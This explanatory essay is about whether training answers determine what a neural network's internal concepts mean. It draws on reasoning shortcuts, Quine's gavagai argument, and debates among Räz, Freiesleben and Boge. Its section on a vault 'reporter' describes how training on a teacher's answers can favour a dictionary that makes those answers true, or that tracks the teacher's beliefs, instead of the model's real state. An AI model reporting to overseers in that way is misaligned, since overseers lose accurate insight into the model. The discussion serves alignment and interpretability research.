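Several interpretations can fit all the evidence, and for a simple enough system one can prove it. Suppose that every input consists of two images, each standing for a hidden bit, 0 or 1. A network looks at the images one at a time and assigns each a bit. A fixed rule then outputs 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match, and developers train the network only on whether this output is right. Call the true bits $a$ and $b$. If the network exchanges 0 and 1 in both images, the output is

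$$|(1-a)-(1-b)| = |a-b|,$$

the same as before. Both versions of the network are right about every possible pair of images, so no amount of this training data can determine which internal state means 0.

With another rule, only one interpretation might fit the evidence. If the rule added the bits, two 0s would give 0 and two 1s would give 2, so a network that swapped 0s and 1s would get these pairs wrong.

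Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, use the two-bit example in a review of systems that combine a network with explicit logical rules. They call it a *reasoning shortcut* when such a system gives the right answers but assigns the wrong meanings to its concepts. The general proof is short. Let $\beta$ be the rule that turns concepts into an answer, and suppose that two different combinations of concepts, $c$ and $c'$, give the same answer:

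$$\beta(c) = \beta(c'), \qquad c \neq c'.$$

If a network that correctly assigns $c$ to certain inputs is changed to assign $c'$ to them instead, every answer stays the same, so we cannot tell from the answers which network is correct. Something else might still rule out the changed network, such as a design that forces it to treat each image separately.

### Wrong digits that add up

In a standard test of these systems, a network reads two handwritten digits, and the only training label is their sum. Suppose the only training examples are a 4 and a 5 with the sum 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the sum 5. A network that reads the digits correctly gets both sums right. So does one that reads the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4, because $3 + 6 = 9$ and $1 + 4 = 5$. There are ten ways to choose the first pair of digits and six ways to choose the second, so 60 readings fit the examples,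 only one of which is correct.

More examples can remove the ambiguity. Two 5s with the sum 10 force the network to read the 5 correctly, and therefore the 4 as well. A 5 and a 3 with the sum 8 then force it to read the 3 and the 2 correctly. Adding labels to the same examples may not be enough. If the original two examples came with the product of the digits as well as the sum, four readings would fit, because exchanging the 4 with the 5, or the 3 with the 2, changes neither the sum nor the product. Marconato and colleagues mistakenly claim that only the correct reading would fit.

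Some wrong readings are easy to repair. If the network has a separate internal state for each digit but gives the states the wrong names, anyone with a few correctly labelled digits can match the states to the digits afterwards. Matching works if the network has learned the intended concepts except for their order and the names of their values, but not if it has merged several concepts into one. For example, one of the 60 readings assigns the value 4 to both the digits 2 and 5. Renaming cannot separate these digits because they produce the same state.

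Merged readings can outnumber the others. If the network in the two-bit example processes both images together, it can assign readings to the four possible pairs in $4^4 = 256$ ways, and 16 of these always give the right output. One of the 16 is correct, three need only reordering or renaming, and the other 12 merge pairs that should be separate. These counts don't show how often training produces each kind, but Marconato and colleagues report that networks are often prone to merging in practice.

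Matching also requires labelled examples, which nobody can supply for a category that nobody recognises. Researchers can still find out which concepts have several readings that fit the training answers, by training several networks and comparing them. The method *bears* rewards the networks for learning different readings while giving the right answers. In a driving task where a car must stop for pedestrians and for red lights, one network might treat pedestrians as red lights and another might treat red lights as pedestrians, while all of them agree about green lights. The disagreement would show that the training answers do not fix the meanings of the pedestrian and red light concepts. Agreement is weaker evidence, since all the networks may have learned the same wrong reading.

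### Rabbits and shiny tubes

In these examples, somebody has listed in advance the concepts the network is supposed to have. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine considered translating a human language without such a list. A linguist studying an unknown language hears people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but "gavagai" could also mean an undetached part of a rabbit, since such parts are present wherever a rabbit is.

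Pointing does not help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but must first translate the local expression for "the same as". If it means "part of the same animal as", the answers will fit "rabbit part" as well as "rabbit". By adjusting several translations together, the linguist can make either one fit everything the speakers say and do. Quine concluded that no further fact makes one translation correct, which is a stronger claim than that the linguist might make a mistake.

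Räz (2023) applies the argument to image classifiers in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*. Bau and colleagues trained a network to recognise scenes, including airfields and hangars, and concluded that it had learned the concept "airplane" in the process. Their method compares the part of an image that activates a unit with regions that another program has labelled. Räz objects that the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars where people see a plane. The labelling program also has a fixed list of concepts, so the best match on the list can still be wrong.

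The plane is an easier case than the rabbit because some shiny tubes with bars are not planes, and an experimenter could show the network pictures of them. Nobody can produce a picture of a rabbit without undetached rabbit parts. Räz recommends combining methods that have different weaknesses, which would help in the plane case but not in the rabbit case.

### A dictionary that makes the teacher right

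A similar problem arises for the reporter in the vault example. Suppose developers could guarantee that the reporter only translates, by looking up the model's internal state in a dictionary and reporting what the state means, and is not a human simulator. They would still need to find the right dictionary. If they train the reporter on a teacher's answers, training will favour any dictionary that makes those answers true.

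Such a dictionary is easy to construct. Suppose a model has ten units that can each be on or off, which makes 1,024 possible states. A teacher has judged whether a diamond is in a vault on 900 occasions, and the model was in a different state each time. The dictionary can define "the diamond is in the vault" to mean that the model is in one of the states for which the teacher said yes. The teacher's 900 answers are then all true by definition, including any that were wrong about the real diamond.

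The same trick would work on an untrained network if its states also differed from case to case. So the existence of a dictionary that fits is no evidence that the model represents diamonds. More generally, Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic is true under some interpretation. An overseer needs answers that are true under the intended interpretation, but the teacher's answers alone do not determine which one that is.

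### Simplicity, causes and function

One reply is that the list of states is suspiciously long. It needs an entry for every case it explains, whereas a good dictionary would be much shorter than the evidence. Suppose someone can write a dictionary in at most $b$ bits. There are fewer than $2^{b+1}$ such dictionaries. If the teacher had answered $n$ yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, each dictionary would fit all the answers with probability $2^{-n}$, so

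$$P(\text{some short dictionary fits}) < 2^{\,b+1-n}.$$

For 100 bits and 900 answers, the probability is below $2^{-799}$. A short dictionary that fits this many answers therefore almost certainly reflects a real connection between the model's states and the answers.

This is a good reply to the trick with the list, but the connection may not be the intended one. For example, the dictionary may have found the model's representation of what the teacher believes. Simplicity also doesn't help when two readings are equally simple, as with the hidden bits. The length of a description depends partly on the language. In a language with a single word for "undetached rabbit part", that translation of "gavagai" would be no longer than "rabbit".

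Another reply is that a word gets its meaning from causal links to the world. "Neptune" refers to a particular planet because astronomers gave it that name in 1846 and other people learned the name from them. A network's features have a history too. Researchers could save copies of a network during training, find out when a feature first appeared and see which inputs activated it then. An arbitrary list of states would have no such history. But a feature can have several causes that occur together. If all the pneumonia scans in a training set came from one hospital, both the disease and the hospital's equipment helped to cause a feature that responds to those scans. An experimenter may be able to separate these two causes with new scans, but could not show the network a rabbit without also showing it the rabbit's parts.

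Some philosophers say instead that a representation means whatever it was selected to detect. A frog will snap at a small dark pellet as well as at a fly. On this view, the frog's detector represents flies, or perhaps food, because catching them helped its ancestors survive, and snapping at the pellet is an error. Being able to call this an error is an advantage over a purely causal account, where the pellet might seem to be part of the meaning because it also sets off the detector.

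For a network, training takes the place of natural selection. But training in the two-bit example selects only for correct outputs, and the outputs are equally correct under both readings. In the driving task, the function of a feature that responds to both pedestrians and red lights might be to detect reasons to stop. That may describe what the network has learned better than "pedestrian" or "red light" does, though it would not reassure someone who needed the car to tell pedestrians from red lights.

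### Patterns in images that look mislabelled

In all these cases, at least one of the competing readings is a human concept. When none is, it is less clear that the category represents anything. One view is that a feature represents whatever activates it, but then it could never be wrong. A more demanding view is that the category must track something beyond the training cases, so that it can succeed or fail on new ones.

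An experiment by Ilyas and colleagues (2019) suggests that some categories people don't use meet this condition. The researchers used *adversarial examples*, images altered in ways that people can barely see but that change a network's answer. For example, they might alter a picture of a dog until a network classified it as a cat, then label it "cat". They chose the new labels at random in one training set, and in another they replaced each class with the next one on the list. The great majority of these images look mislabelled to people.

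The researchers then trained new networks on these images and tested them on ordinary pictures with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the networks were right about 63% of the time after training on the random labels and 44% after training on the shifted ones. Normal training gave about 95%, and guessing would give 10%. The 44% is more surprising because a network that had learned from the visible objects in the shifted set would have given each ordinary picture the next class's label and been wrong almost every time. The networks must have learned mainly from the faint alterations, which must therefore have something in common with unaltered pictures of the labeled class.

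In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) takes the work of Ilyas and colleagues as evidence that networks learn both human and non-human concepts. He suggests a texture typical of sweaters as a possible non-human concept. People have little use for it because other features are more predictive and easier to recognise from a distance. Freiesleben speculates that useful non-human concepts probably far outnumber the concepts people use.

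The philosopher Cameron Buckner raised another possibility in 2020, that these patterns are artefacts of how networks process images. An artefact can still be useful. A lens flare comes from the camera's optics, but it reliably indicates a bright light nearby. Accurate predictions therefore don't show whether a pattern belongs to the cats or depends on the network that detects it.

Further tests could narrow down the interpretations. If the pattern belongs to cats, it should also appear in photographs of other cats taken with a different camera, and networks of a very different design should be able to use it. If it disappears with the new camera, it probably came from how the original pictures were taken or processed. If only one kind of network can use it, it is more likely to be an artefact in Buckner's sense.

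### Concepts, proxies and the people who name them

Freiesleben calls a concept human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. By this definition, a category learned by a model can become a human concept. For example, pathologists now use the tumour-adipose feature, which researchers first found as a cluster in a network. The chess concepts that grandmasters learned from AlphaZero are a borderline case, because the players' moves improved but nobody could say exactly what the examples had in common.

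Freiesleben also sets two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must be active on instances of the concept, and deleting or altering it must remove or change the concept's role in the network's predictions. He argues that Bau and colleagues' results do not meet these conditions. Even in their best examples, the region that activated a unit overlapped with the labelled region by at most 30%, and they counted anything above 4% as a match. In one network, 37 units matched "airplane".

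Removing matched units reduced performance on the relevant classes by only about 8% on average, which Freiesleben counts as evidence against the claim that single units represent concepts. It is less clear evidence that the network lacks the concepts, because other units may carry the same information. Freiesleben describes Räz as finding the evidence for concepts in single units compelling, but Räz also writes that networks spread concepts over many units and sometimes over several layers, so their views are closer than this description suggests.

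Räz is more concerned with the role people play in identifying concepts. Someone has to choose examples of a concept or recognise it in the images that activate a unit, and a limited set of examples never completely determines a concept's meaning. For example, pictures of women that mostly show them indoors could also be examples of indoor scenes. Räz suggests testing the methods on artificial datasets that also label the intermediate concepts, such as the parts of an animal. This would show how often a method finds the right concept, but only for concepts that somebody had thought to label.

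In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) is more reluctant to say that networks have concepts at all. He requires concepts to be fairly stable but open to revision, and to combine systematically with one another. One of his examples is a dog that treats a second dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, and always treats a third dog as a threat. The first dog seems to have separate concepts of the individual dogs and of the roles they can play, because it can combine them differently.

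Boge thinks that networks instead develop *functional concept proxies*. A proxy in this sense is a part of the network, not a property of the data. It gives the network some of the abilities that a concept gives a person, but in some circumstances it fails in ways that reveal how it differs from a concept.

Such a proxy might still track something that people have overlooked. Researchers often compare networks that rely on misleading cues to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended signals from people. Boge describes the opposite case as the *Actually Smart Hans* problem, where a network relies on features of the data that generalise well but for which no human has a concept. He discusses AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. In a 2020 competition, about two thirds of its predictions were as accurate as experimental measurements, but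 such accuracy doesn't by itself help scientists better understand how a protein's sequence determines its shape.

### Which disagreements change a prediction?

Some of the disagreement among these philosophers is about words. Suppose a network has a category that predicts well on new data but no person can understand. Freiesleben would call it a non-human concept, Räz non-conceptual content, and Boge a functional concept proxy. Switching from one term to another gives no reason to expect the network to behave differently.

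Boge's reasons for his term lead to a prediction. If a network has only a proxy for "red", the proxy might work on cars and traffic lights but fail on an unfamiliar combination, such as a red banana. A network that has the concept should cope with most such combinations. An experimenter could test this without first deciding what to call the category. If people cannot recognise the category, though, the experimenter would need another way to find out which answers were right.

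Whether it matters that a network has exchanged 0 and 1 depends on what else uses the bits. If the system only checks whether the bits differ, the exchange only changes their names. But if a developer adds a rule that sounds an alarm whenever the first bit is 1, the two versions of the network will sound it in opposite cases. Similarly, as long as no possible observation could separate Quine's translations "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part", an overseer loses nothing by choosing the simpler one. But the plane and shiny tube interpretations lead to different predictions, so a targeted measurement can decide between them.

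Marconato and colleagues show that a seemingly harmless confusion between categories can become dangerous when a network is reused. In their driving example, a car that confuses pedestrians with red lights still stops whenever it should, though its explanation may cite a red light when there was only a pedestrian. Developers then reuse the network in an ambulance, with a new rule that allows it to cross red lights in an emergency. In an emergency, the ambulance would drive on when there are pedestrians in the road. Testing every combination of pedestrians and lights under the old rule would not have revealed this problem, because the correct and confused readings lead to the same decision in every case.
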